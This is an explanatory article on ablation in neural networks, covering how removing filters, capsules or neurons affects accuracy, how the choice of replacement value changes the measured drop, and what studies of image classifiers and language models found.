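# What removing filters and capsules shows about a neural network

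## Filters, capsules and what it means to remove them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the scene in it, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors on example images. The trained network works, often very well, but nothing indicates what any of its few million weights is for.

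One way to study a trained network is to switch off one piece of it, leave all the other weights unchanged, run the test images through it again and measure how much the accuracy falls. This is usually called ablation, or simply removal. The piece, called a unit, can be a neuron (which computes a single number), a filter or a capsule. Switching off a unit means making its output independent of the input, so that later layers receive the same value from it for every image.

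### Filters and feature maps

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image and produces one sum at every stop. Suppose an image is three pixels high and four wide, black (0) in the left half and white (1) in the right, so that each row is 0 0 1 1. Suppose the filter is two by two, with −1 on the left and +1 on the right in both rows. In the leftmost position it covers four black pixels, and the sum is 0. One step to the right it covers a black column and a white one. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the sum is 2. In the rightmost position it covers four white pixels, the pluses and minuses cancel, and the sum is 0 again. One row further down, the filter gives the same three sums. The grid of results is the filter's feature map:

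```
0  2  0
0  2  0
```

The map is high exactly where the image changes from dark to light. An edge from light to dark would give −2, which many networks change to 0 before passing the map to the next layer.

Filters in later layers work the same way, except that they slide across all the feature maps of the previous layer at once, so they can combine edges into textures and textures into objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers (layers made of filters) and 512 filters in the last of them. One of those 512 produces high values where a photograph shows an aeroplane, although the training labels named only scenes, not objects.

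Removing a filter means setting its whole map to 0. In the toy example, all six numbers become 0 for every image. Setting only one cell to 0 would disable the edge detector at that spot but leave it working everywhere else, because the same weights produce every cell.

### The capsule network of 2017

A feature map holds one number per position. A capsule can hold more because it is a group of neurons whose outputs are treated as a vector. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed a design in which the vector's length represents the probability that a certain object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and slant. To make the length usable as a probability, a squashing function keeps it below 1. It changes a raw length of *s* to *s*²/(1 + *s*²), so 3 becomes 0.9 and 0.1 becomes about 0.01.

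Their network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, 28 pixels by 28.

| Layer | Units | Output for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 256 filters, each 9 × 9 | 256 feature maps, each 20 × 20 |
| Primary capsules | 32 types at 6 × 6 positions, 1,152 in all | 1,152 vectors of 8 numbers |
| Class capsules | 10, one per digit | 10 vectors of 16 numbers |
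| Decoder | 3 fully connected layers | a redrawn image of 784 pixels |

The convolution layer is ordinary. Each primary capsule consists of eight more filters, whose outputs at one position form its vector. The capsule multiplies this vector by learned matrices to form a prediction for each of the ten class capsules. Each class capsule computes a weighted sum of the predictions it receives and squashes the result. The network outputs the digit whose class capsule has the longest vector. The decoder is not used to choose the digit. During training, it reconstructs the input from the 16 numbers in the correct class capsule, and the reconstruction error pushes those numbers to describe how the digit was written, such as its slant, width and stroke thickness.

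Routing sets how much weight each primary capsule has in those sums, and gives more weight to capsules whose predictions agree with the class capsule's output. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) notes that routing runs again for every image, in testing as well as in training. Removing one capsule can therefore change how much the others contribute.

Papers differ on what counts as one capsule. Sabour and colleagues count 1,152 primary capsules, one for each type at each position. *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023), which reports the drop in performance after removing filters and capsules from capsule networks, describes the same layer as 32 capsules. Removing one of the 32 deletes 288 numbers, compared with eight for one of the 1,152, so a larger drop would be no surprise.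 Removing a whole type is more like removing a filter, since it clears every position. Removing a class capsule teaches the experimenter nothing, because the result is fixed by construction. If the capsule for the digit 7 has its length set to zero, it can never be the longest, so accuracy on sevens goes to zero.

### The performance drop

For a unit *u* and a value *c* that takes the place of its output, the performance drop is

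drop(*u*, *c*) = score(intact network) − score(network with *u* held at *c*)

with both scores on the same images, usually images that played no part in training. The idea is old. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit in the late 1980s as the error without it minus the error with it. They also explained why inspecting the weights is a poor substitute. A unit with large outgoing weights may matter little, because its effects cancel out further on or because its output hardly varies. In one of their tests a network had four inputs, the first of which settled the answer by itself, while the second merely correlated with the answer at 0.6. After training, the second input had a weight of 1.23 against 3.15 for the first, which looks like a respectable supporting role. Its removal cost next to nothing. Removal of the first input raised the error by 5.36.

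The drop measures how much a particular trained network's performance relies on a unit, on stated inputs and with a stated replacement value. These qualifications are easy to forget, and forgetting the one about inputs is the most misleading. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a single filter that had high values on beds from a classifier of 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The network relies on the filter a good deal for youth hostels but hardly at all for places in general. These results are consistent because, with equally many images per class, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, and a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers that average by only about 0.06 points.

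Removing part of a network can also raise its accuracy on some classes. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small digit classifier and removed its hidden neurons one at a time. Removing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. They suspected that training had given up a few correct fives to get many more of the other digits right.

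All of these experiments use zero as the replacement value. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), however, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues preferred the average when they froze the memory of a network that controlled simulated robot arms, because a sudden zero can itself disrupt the layers that follow.

### Needed or sufficient

A removal test deletes chosen units and shows whether the network needed them. A keep-only test deletes all the other units in the layer and shows whether the chosen ones suffice. The two tests can lead to different conclusions about the same units, even in a layer of only four.

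Suppose a layer has four units, A, B, C and D, each of which outputs 1 (on) or 0 (off). Removing a unit means setting its output to 0. The network sorts photographs into "ski resort" and "other", and half the photographs are of ski resorts. C and D respond to the colour of the sky and have no influence on the answer. A and B can be wired in two ways. In the either-or network, both turn on for snow, which appears in all the ski resort photographs and none of the others, and the answer is "ski resort" if at least one of them is on. In the both-required network, A turns on for snow and B for a chairlift. Every ski resort photograph has both, the others have at most one, and the answer is "ski resort" only if A and B are both on.

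| Network | Intact | A removed | Only A kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both-required | 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the either-or network, removing A does not lower accuracy, yet A can do the whole task when it is the only unit kept. In the both-required network, accuracy falls to chance both when A is removed and when only A is kept. An experimenter who ran only the removal test on this second network might well call A the ski-resort unit.

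Removing A and B together would have revealed the duplicate in the either-or network. Dai and colleagues mention joint removals as a check for redundancy, where several units carry the same usable information, but add that there are soon too many combinations to test. A layer of 512 filters contains 130,816 pairs and many more triples.

Bau and colleagues ran both tests on VGG-16. Using training images, they ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a two-way test where guessing scores 50%. On new images, removing the top 20 filters lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5%. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was 77.7%. So the 20 filters were needed and very nearly enough for this one class. With only those 20 filters, the network scored 2.1% when choosing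 among all 365 scenes, compared with 53.3% when intact.

### Two practices with one name

The phrase "ablation study" covers two different practices. Some researchers damage a trained network to learn how it works. Others leave a component out of a design, train the reduced design from scratch and compare the results, to show that the component is worth including. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) observe that deep-learning researchers typically make their changes before training, often to justify a design choice they have already made.

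Removing the capsule network's decoder after training has a different effect from training without its redrawing task. When Sabour and colleagues trained their network without that task, its test error was 0.35% instead of 0.25%, which is some evidence that redrawing helps the network learn. But removing the decoder from the trained network does not change the error, because the decoder is not used for classification.

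Even among components that contribute to the answer, training a network without a part and removing that part from a finished network can give different rankings of which parts matter most. Hütten and colleagues studied detection transformers, which locate and label objects using attention layers rather than filters or capsules. The designers of one such network, DETR, had trained a version without any encoder blocks and lost only 3.9 points of detection score. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the encoder's attention layers to be the least sensitive of the parts they planned to damage. In the finished network, those layers were the most sensitive. Setting half of the targeted weights to zero lowered the score for box placement by 39 points. The two figures are not directly comparable because the scores and the extent of the damage differ. The reversal in rank still makes sense, because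 a network trained without a part can learn to manage without it, while a finished network has had no chance to adapt.

Researchers who damage trained networks to study them borrow the method from brain research. Meyes and colleagues start from experiments in which neuroscientists destroy a small area of an animal's brain and infer its function from what the animal can no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had already applied the word "ablation" to engineered systems in the 1970s. He argued that even the people who build a system of many parts may not know what each part contributes.

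The method also has roots in pruning, which removes units or weights to make a network smaller while keeping its accuracy. Sietsma and Dow (1988) trained networks larger than the task required, then inspected them, removing units whose output never changed and merging units with near-identical outputs. They remarked that this also revealed something about how the network worked. Lesion experiments remove units in much the same way, but they use the size and pattern of the resulting harm as evidence, whereas people who prune look for units whose loss does no harm and often retrain the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy. In the small digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues trained, removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and removing another lowered it by 1.4. They marked the second as a candidate for pruning and concentrated on working out what the first had been doing.

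Mozer and Smolensky wanted their measure to help them both shrink a network and understand it. They were surprised that they could often remove a hidden unit and keep performance above the required level without further training. They concluded that the network was not spreading its solution across all the hidden units. They may be right, but the either-or network above would produce the same result with two active units, each a full substitute for the other. Large drops are ambiguous too, since a unit may matter because it does one specialised job or because suddenly removing it disrupts everything downstream. So although a drop is simple to measure, it is hard to say what it shows about the inside of the network.

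## What is put in place of a removed unit

Removing a unit means replacing its output with another value, which the experimenter has to choose. The next layer multiplies the unit's output by a weight and adds the product to everything else it receives, so some number has to go into the sum. Even cutting the unit's outgoing connections gives the same sums as setting its output to zero. A filter has no null value for its output, and Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass* that the same is true of a component in a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

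Much of the evidence on how the choice of replacement affects the result comes from language models, which predict the next word of a text using attention heads and layers of neurons instead of filters. Replacing a unit's output involves the same arithmetic in both kinds of network.

### Five substitutes

It helps to split a unit's output on an image *x* into two parts:

output(*x*) = average + deviation(*x*)

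A unit's output can be split into its average over many images and its deviation from that average on a particular image. Only the deviation carries information about the particular image. The average is the same for every image, but later layers were trained with it present and may depend on it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study that removed attention heads from language models, uses this split to explain why the two most common substitutes, zero and the mean, measure different things. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation.

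Replacing a unit's output with zero is simple and needs no data, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Whether later layers received zeros from a unit in training depends on the unit. In networks that use ReLU, a step that turns negative outputs into 0, a filter that detects a rare pattern outputs 0 almost everywhere. But if a unit's output always lies between 2 and 4, later layers receive a 0 from it only when an experimenter sets the output to 0.

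Setting a unit to its mean keeps it at its average level, but the unit may never actually take that value. For a feature map, the experimenter can use one mean for the whole map or a separate mean for each position. With a filter that responds to sky, separate means would give a map that is high at the top and low at the bottom. The mean also depends on which images are averaged. The bed filter that Zhou and colleagues removed has high values on youth hostels, so its mean over youth hostels alone is high. Holding the filter at that mean would still signal a bed to later layers, and might not harm the recognition of youth hostels. The mean over all 365 kinds of place is much lower and would remove that signal.

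A third option, called resampling, is to replace the unit's value with the one it takes when the network processes another, randomly chosen image. This removes the link to the current image, and the new value is one the unit can produce. But it carries information about the wrong image, and it may not fit the other units' values.

Instead of a random image, the experimenter can use a counterfactual, an input that matches the original except in the one respect under study. For the bed filter, this might be the same bedroom with the bed painted out. Only the information about the bed is lost, and the copied value is likely to fit the values around it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation, because the substitute still depends on the input and can carry useful information about it. They add that researchers have to devise the pairs by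 hand for every new task. In one well-known test, a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and researchers make the counterfactual by swapping in other names, a cleaner change than most photographs allow.

Li and Janson propose replacing the unit's output with the single constant that leaves the network's loss (its average error) as small as possible. They keep all the weights frozen, start from the mean and improve it by small corrections, much as in training. Like zero and the mean, the fitted constant removes everything the unit conveyed about individual inputs. It can also be a value that later layers never received in training, but no other constant gives a lower loss.

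Capsules come closest to having a natural null value, since a vector of length 0 is designed to mean that the part is absent. The mean is a stranger replacement. Suppose a capsule outputs (0.8, 0) for a stroke that slants one way in one image and (0, 0.8) for a stroke that slants the other way in another. The mean is (0.4, 0.4), with a length of about 0.57. This is a weaker signal for a stroke with an in-between slant, which neither image contained.

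### The same unit, five different drops

Two small networks show how far apart the results can be. Each makes a two-way decision and gets every image right when intact.

In one example, a network has a unit that is always on, with an output of 4 on images of class A and 2 on images of class B. The two classes are equally common. The other units add 0.5 on class A and subtract 0.5 on class B, and the network answers A if the sum exceeds 3. When the network is intact, the sum is 4.5 on class A and 1.5 on class B, so every answer is right. Setting the unit to zero changes the sums to 0.5 and −0.5, so the network always answers B and is right half the time. Setting the unit to its mean of 3 instead gives sums of 3.5 and 2.5, and every answer is still right.

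The second has a unit that is rarely on. It outputs 10 on positive images, which are one in ten, and 0 on all others. The network adds a bias of −0.5 and answers "positive" if the result is above 0. If the unit is set to zero, the result is always −0.5, so the network misses every positive image but is right on the other 90%. If the unit is held at its mean of 1, the result is always 0.5, so the network calls every image positive and is right on only 10%.

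The table gives the performance drop in points of accuracy.

| Substitute | Always-on unit | Rarely-on unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 10 |
| Mean | 0 | 90 |
| Value from a random image | 50 | 18 |
| Value from an image of the other class | 100 | 100 |
| Best constant | 0 | 10 |

An experimenter who used only zero would conclude that the always-on unit matters five times as much as the rarely-on one, while one who used only the mean would rank them the other way. The always-on unit is informative, but the other units can separate the classes without it. Setting it to zero lowers accuracy only because the threshold of 3 suits a unit that always contributes at least 2. The rarely-on unit is its network's only evidence. Without it, the network can only give every image the same answer, and the best such answer, "negative", is right on 90% of images. So losing the unit's information lowers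 accuracy by 10 points, and the other 80 points lost under the mean come from a bad replacement value.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input, while spoofing is the harm done by the value inserted in its place. The inserted value may make the network treat the image as a different one, or it may contradict the rest of the evidence and put the network in a state that no training image ever produced. An experimenter who wants to know how much a network needs a unit's information is trying to measure only deletion.

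The argument for the fitted constant is that it minimizes spoofing. Let *g*(*c*) be the loss when the unit is held at *c*. If the substitute is instead drawn at random, independently of the input, the expected loss is the average of *g*(*c*) over the possible draws. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so no such substitute can have a lower loss than the best constant. For the rarely-on unit, a random image supplies the value 0 nine times in ten, for a loss of 10 points, and the value 10 one time in ten, for a loss of 90. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18, compared with 10 for the best constant. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing, since the constant carries no more information about the input than the random substitute does.

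Li and Janson measured the spoofing share in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by removing attention heads and neuron layers one at a time on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero, 17.7% of the damage under resampling and 33.0% of the damage under the mean. On this reading, most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero came from the zero itself, not from losing the component. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson took the counterfactual as the best of the older methods, and its ranking was much closer to the best constant's (a rank correlation of 0.907) than to zero's (0.590). This is one task in one small language model, so the percentages may be very different for filters.

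The fitted constant takes an optimisation for every unit, and it can mislead in the same way as the mean. If the experimenter fits it only on images of youth hostels, the best constant for the bed filter is a high value, and the filter will look useless for recognising youth hostels. The fit needs images with and without beds.

Experimenters don't always want to measure the effect of deletion. Someone who plans to cut a filter out of a network to save computation does, and should test zero because the next layer will get zero. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero partly for a similar reason, as a deliberately harsh test of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. It treats a large drop in the score only as evidence that the network needs the heads under that treatment. The paper also tried the mean, but this hardly distinguished its two groups of heads, because removing either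 group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

### Zero and the mean in image classifiers

In the best-known comparison on filters, setting removed feature maps to zero did markedly less damage than setting them to their mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They removed feature maps in growing numbers and held each one at either zero or its mean over the training images, with a separate mean for each position in the map. They used zero in all their other experiments. They warned that a value far from a unit's usual range could be disastrous for the network, but they did not explain why the mean did more harm than zero.

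The rarely-on unit suggests a possible reason. These networks use ReLU, so a filter that detects an uncommon pattern will output 0 in most places on most images, and its mean will be a small positive value that hardly any image produces. Because Morcos and colleagues replaced many maps at once, later layers would have received weak signals of many patterns at the same time. If this explanation is right, using the mean should do the most harm in filters that are seldom active and little harm in filters that respond to nearly every image. The comparison pools all the maps, so it cannot show whether this is the case.

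In many convolutional networks there is a further trap, which can make an intended zero come out as some other number. These networks have a step called batch normalisation between the filter and the ReLU. In a trained network it rescales every value *z* in a filter's map as follows:

result = γ × (*z* − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the filter's mean and variance recorded during training, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. If an experimenter removes the filter by setting its weights and bias to zero, *z* is 0 for every image, but the result is β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), which is usually not 0.

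Suppose a filter's output is set to zero before normalisation, with μ = −3, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. Ignoring ε, the normalised output is (0 + 3)/2 + 0.5 = 2 at every position and for every image, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. If μ were +3, the normalised output would be −1, which ReLU would change to 0. Both cases count as removal, but the replacement value is not chosen deliberately and differs from filter to filter, so ranking filters by their drops would compare unlike treatments. Setting the map to zero after the normalisation and the ReLU avoids this problem, as does setting γ and β to zero as well.

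Zhou and colleagues describe removing a unit by setting its weight and bias to 0. This silences the unit in the version of AlexNet that produced their bed-filter result, because that network has no batch normalisation. They also tested ResNet18, which uses batch normalisation throughout, and an AlexNet to which they had added it, but they do not say how they handled the normalisation in those networks. If they left it unchanged, some of the removed filters output a non-zero constant instead of 0. Morcos and colleagues changed the units' outputs instead of their weights, which avoids the problem provided that the change comes after the normalisation.

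### When the substitutes disagree

Language models provide a real example of an always-on unit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz picked 12 neurons that had a strong effect when set to zero, and measured the model's margin, its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%. The result passed the usual checks: setting 12 random neurons to zero did nothing, and setting the original 12 to zero on ten new questions still cut the margin by 24%.

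Yet when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions, or with their mean over those questions, the margin hardly changed. A neuron's output typically had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average by only 0.12, so another question supplied almost the same value. The model depended on these neurons being at their usual level, but there was no sign that they carried anything about Paris or Stockholm. Finding this out took substitute values from similar inputs, because the comparison with random neurons shows only that the chosen neurons are special in some way.

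Yavuz found no such gap in a second experiment, which used questions that take two steps. For example, answering who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* requires identifying Simba and then Scar. For each question he again picked 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting them to zero lowered the margin by a median of 131% of its original size, enough to put the wrong answer ahead, and using values from a different question lowered it by 137%. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 11 questions.

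Replacing a unit's output with zero or with its mean will also give similar results when the mean is close to zero. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, ran both versions of a removal experiment on seven language models. In five of them, the drops in performance under the two substitutes had a correlation of 0.988 or higher. The mean outputs in these models were around a ten-thousandth or less, so the substitutes were nearly equal. In GPT-2, where the means often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak support for a result unless the means are some way from zero. An experimenter can check this, and compare each unit's mean with its spread, before removing anything.

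A result may also survive a change of substitute because it concerns the pattern of effects rather than their size. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether neurons that matter for one kind of task matter less for other kinds. They repeated their removals in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with three substitutes. The counterfactual was a nearly identical question with a different right answer. Each cell of the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks of the same kind and then on tasks of different kinds.

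| Neurons chosen for | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The first number is larger than the second in every cell, so the pattern does not depend on the substitute, but the sizes of the drops do. The counterfactual always does the most damage to tasks of the same kind. Han and colleagues expected this, because the counterfactual withholds information and also pushes the model towards a wrong answer, like the value from the other class in the earlier table. Whether zero or the mean does more damage varies from row to row. So it would be unwise to quote any one of these drops as the amount by which the model relies on its neurons for physical reasoning.

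How Han and colleagues chose their neurons probably explains much of the contrast with Yavuz's first experiment. Yavuz estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying its output by the answer's sensitivity to it, so a neuron with a large, constant output can score highly. Han and colleagues instead multiplied the sensitivity by the difference between the neuron's outputs on the two versions of a question. A neuron with a constant output scores zero on this measure, even if the model depends heavily on that output. Their selection therefore excluded the neurons for which zeroing and resampling give the most different results.

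### Combinations that no input produces

The standard objection to replacing a unit's output with zero is that zero may lie outside the range of values that later layers received in training. The drop in performance then partly reflects how the network responds to an unfamiliar state, which makes it weaker evidence of what the unit did. Copying a value from a real input only partly solves this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that two values that each occur naturally can form a pair that the network would not naturally produce.

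Suppose a layer has two units, and every real input gives a pair of outputs within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0) and therefore outside the range of real inputs, although each value is ordinary by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that copying single values will eventually produce such a point unless the real outputs fill a box whose sides line up with the units, so that every combination of allowed values is also allowed. They also measured such shifts with three common methods of altering a language model's internal states.

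An unnatural state does not necessarily invalidate the experiment. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it makes no difference to the computation being studied, for instance because the next layer's weights cancel it out. They call it pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on normal inputs. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious can depend on what the researcher wants to claim.

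Distance from a network's natural states can be a poor guide to whether an intervention is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the normal test inputs, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions had worked by activating the pathways. Two standard measures of distance from natural states were poor at identifying these misleading interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the measures did worse than guessing in all four models, which means that the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the sound ones.

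Their check of unmodified models is more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons working outside their normal range, but in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. The check can also miss a pathway in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. These interventions were meant to steer a model to a particular answer, whereas the main worry about removals is that accuracy falls for the wrong reason. The low figures therefore do not show that abnormal states are rare when a researcher sets filters to zero.

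Strange combinations are a bigger concern in keep-only tests, which replace nearly everything. Oskin ran both removal and keep-only tests on a language model, using zero, the mean and resampling as substitutes. When he removed the components he had identified as behind a prediction, the prediction changed in 81% of cases with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampling. When he kept those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. His explanation is that many of the other components make the predicted word less likely. Setting them to zero removes that effect, so the few remaining components can produce the word more easily than they would in the intact model.

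The keep-only result for the 20 ski-resort filters of VGG-16 also came from setting the other 492 filters to zero, all at once. Zero may be a fairer choice there, since the layers that follow a ReLU often receive zeros from a filter. But if some of those 492 filters normally provide evidence against "ski resort", the test removed that evidence too, and the same 20 filters might score lower with the others held at their means.

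## Removing filters from image classifiers

Two papers from 2018 started a long argument about what removing filters reveals about an image classifier. Morcos and colleagues found that filters with a strong preference for one class mattered no more than other filters, and suggested that they might even do harm. Zhou and colleagues found that removing one such filter could ruin the recognition of a particular class. Both findings hold because Morcos and colleagues averaged the damage over all classes, while Zhou and colleagues also looked for the class that suffered most.

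### Memorised labels and fragile networks

Morcos and colleagues began by asking why some networks do well on new images while others do well only on the images they were trained on. A network can label every training image correctly by learning what each kind of object looks like, or by memorising a separate answer for each image. To force networks to memorise, the researchers shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". No pattern connects an image to a shuffled label, so a network can only get the label right by memorising it.

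They did this with three networks.

| Network | Images | Units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of neurons, no filters | MNIST digits | Neurons in every layer |
| 11 layers, convolutional | CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes | Feature maps in the last three layers |
| ResNet-50, 50 layers, convolutional | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | Feature maps in the last three layers |

After training, they removed units in random order, a few more each time, and recorded the accuracy at every step. Plotting accuracy against the share of units removed gives a cumulative removal curve. They repeated this with ten random orders so that the result didn't depend on any single one. They measured accuracy on the training images, since a network trained on fully shuffled labels can only guess on new images. Every curve therefore starts near 100% and ends at chance, and the networks differ in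 how soon the curve falls.

As units were removed, accuracy fell sooner in networks that had memorised shuffled labels, although more shuffling did not always make the fall steeper. The two smaller networks showed the same difference when random noise was added to all their units instead. Morcos and colleagues' explanation is that storing thousands of unrelated answers uses more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern does, so a unit picked at random is more likely to be in use.

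Useful classifiers aren't trained on shuffled labels, so the researchers also trained 200 networks on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks had the same layout and differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. Removing filters reduced accuracy less in the five networks that did best on new images than in the five that did worst.

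They compared all 200 networks by the area under each one's curve. Suppose a network scores 100% with all its units, 95% with a quarter removed, 80% with half removed, 50% with three quarters removed and 10% with all removed. Its area is 70% of the maximum. A more fragile network that scores 100%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% at the same points has an area of 46%. Across the 200 networks, a larger area went with a smaller error on new images. But the networks formed separate clusters rather than a smooth line, and the learning rate may have influenced both the area and the error, so the comparison does not show that robustness to removal makes a network generalise well.

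Sensitivity to removing filters could still be a useful warning sign. Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks twice with each of 96 combinations of training settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between the area under the curve and accuracy on new images. They then repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. This pick was the most accurate of the 48 in 13% of draws and among the top five in 83%, compared with 2% and 10% for a random pick. On average, it was about one percentage point less accurate than the best. Removing filters therefore gave a fair idea of how well a network would do on new images without testing it on any. The researchers called this a proof of principle and left harder data sets to later work.

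A removal curve has to run well past the first few units, because a network that has memorised its training data can look robust if the experiment stops too early. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels using dropout, a method that switches off a random share of the units at every training step. With dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%, the networks lost little accuracy until about the same share of units had been removed, and then accuracy fell quickly. The researchers' explanation is that such a network can keep just enough copies of its stored answers to withstand the dropout used in training.

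### Measuring class selectivity

The removal curves describe networks. To find out which units a network relies on, Morcos and colleagues turned to class selectivity, borrowing an index from neuroscience. They averaged each feature map over all its positions and then over all the test images of each class, and calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the filter's average output on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average output on all the other classes. A filter that averages 4 on frogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity index of 0.6. The index is 0 if the filter responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

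A filter with a low selectivity index can still be informative. A filter that always outputs 4 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five has a μ_rest of 16/9, or about 1.8, so its selectivity is only 0.38. Yet its output always rules out half the classes, which is one bit of information. A perfect frog detector has a selectivity of 1 but supplies only 0.47 bits on average, because on nine images in ten it only rules out frogs. Morcos and colleagues knew of this weakness. They repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures information in bits, and reached much the same conclusions.

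One study removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in the network's loss on test images. In the MNIST network the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective neurons could be removed with almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers; in the later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. In ResNet-50, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

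CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation, the rescaling step described earlier, withstood filter removal better than networks trained without it. Their filters were less selective but carried more mutual information about the class. This added to the case against selective filters, and Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might be harmful. They also warned that studying a network by finding the images that most excite a single unit could mislead researchers. They measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether the same holds for features such as fur or wheels.

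The correlations are not enough to support the suggestion that selective filters are harmful. If removing a filter lowers accuracy only slightly, the filter still helps slightly. To show harm, an experimenter would have to find that accuracy rises when selective filters are removed. Comparing networks with and without batch normalisation cannot show harm either, because batch normalisation changes much else about how a network trains.

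### One filter, one class

Zhou and colleagues accepted the finding about overall accuracy but also examined accuracy on individual classes. They removed filters one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained both on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. For each removal, they calculated the drop in accuracy for every class and called the largest the max class accuracy drop.

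The bed filter described earlier was one of several striking cases. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, removing a filter that responded to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. More than half the filters in the last convolutional layer of the Places network lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, but no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

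Removing the bed filter lowered the overall score by 0.2 points, or about 73 points summed across the 365 classes. Youth hostels lost 23 of those points and bedrooms lost 15, so these two classes account for about half of the total, though this is a rough estimate because the overall scores are rounded. The other 363 classes lost about 0.1 points each on average.

Removing several filters hurt a class much more than removing one. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed the filter whose removal hurt the class most, then the one whose removal hurt it most with the first already gone, and so on. Removing five such filters lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of filters had a negligible effect.

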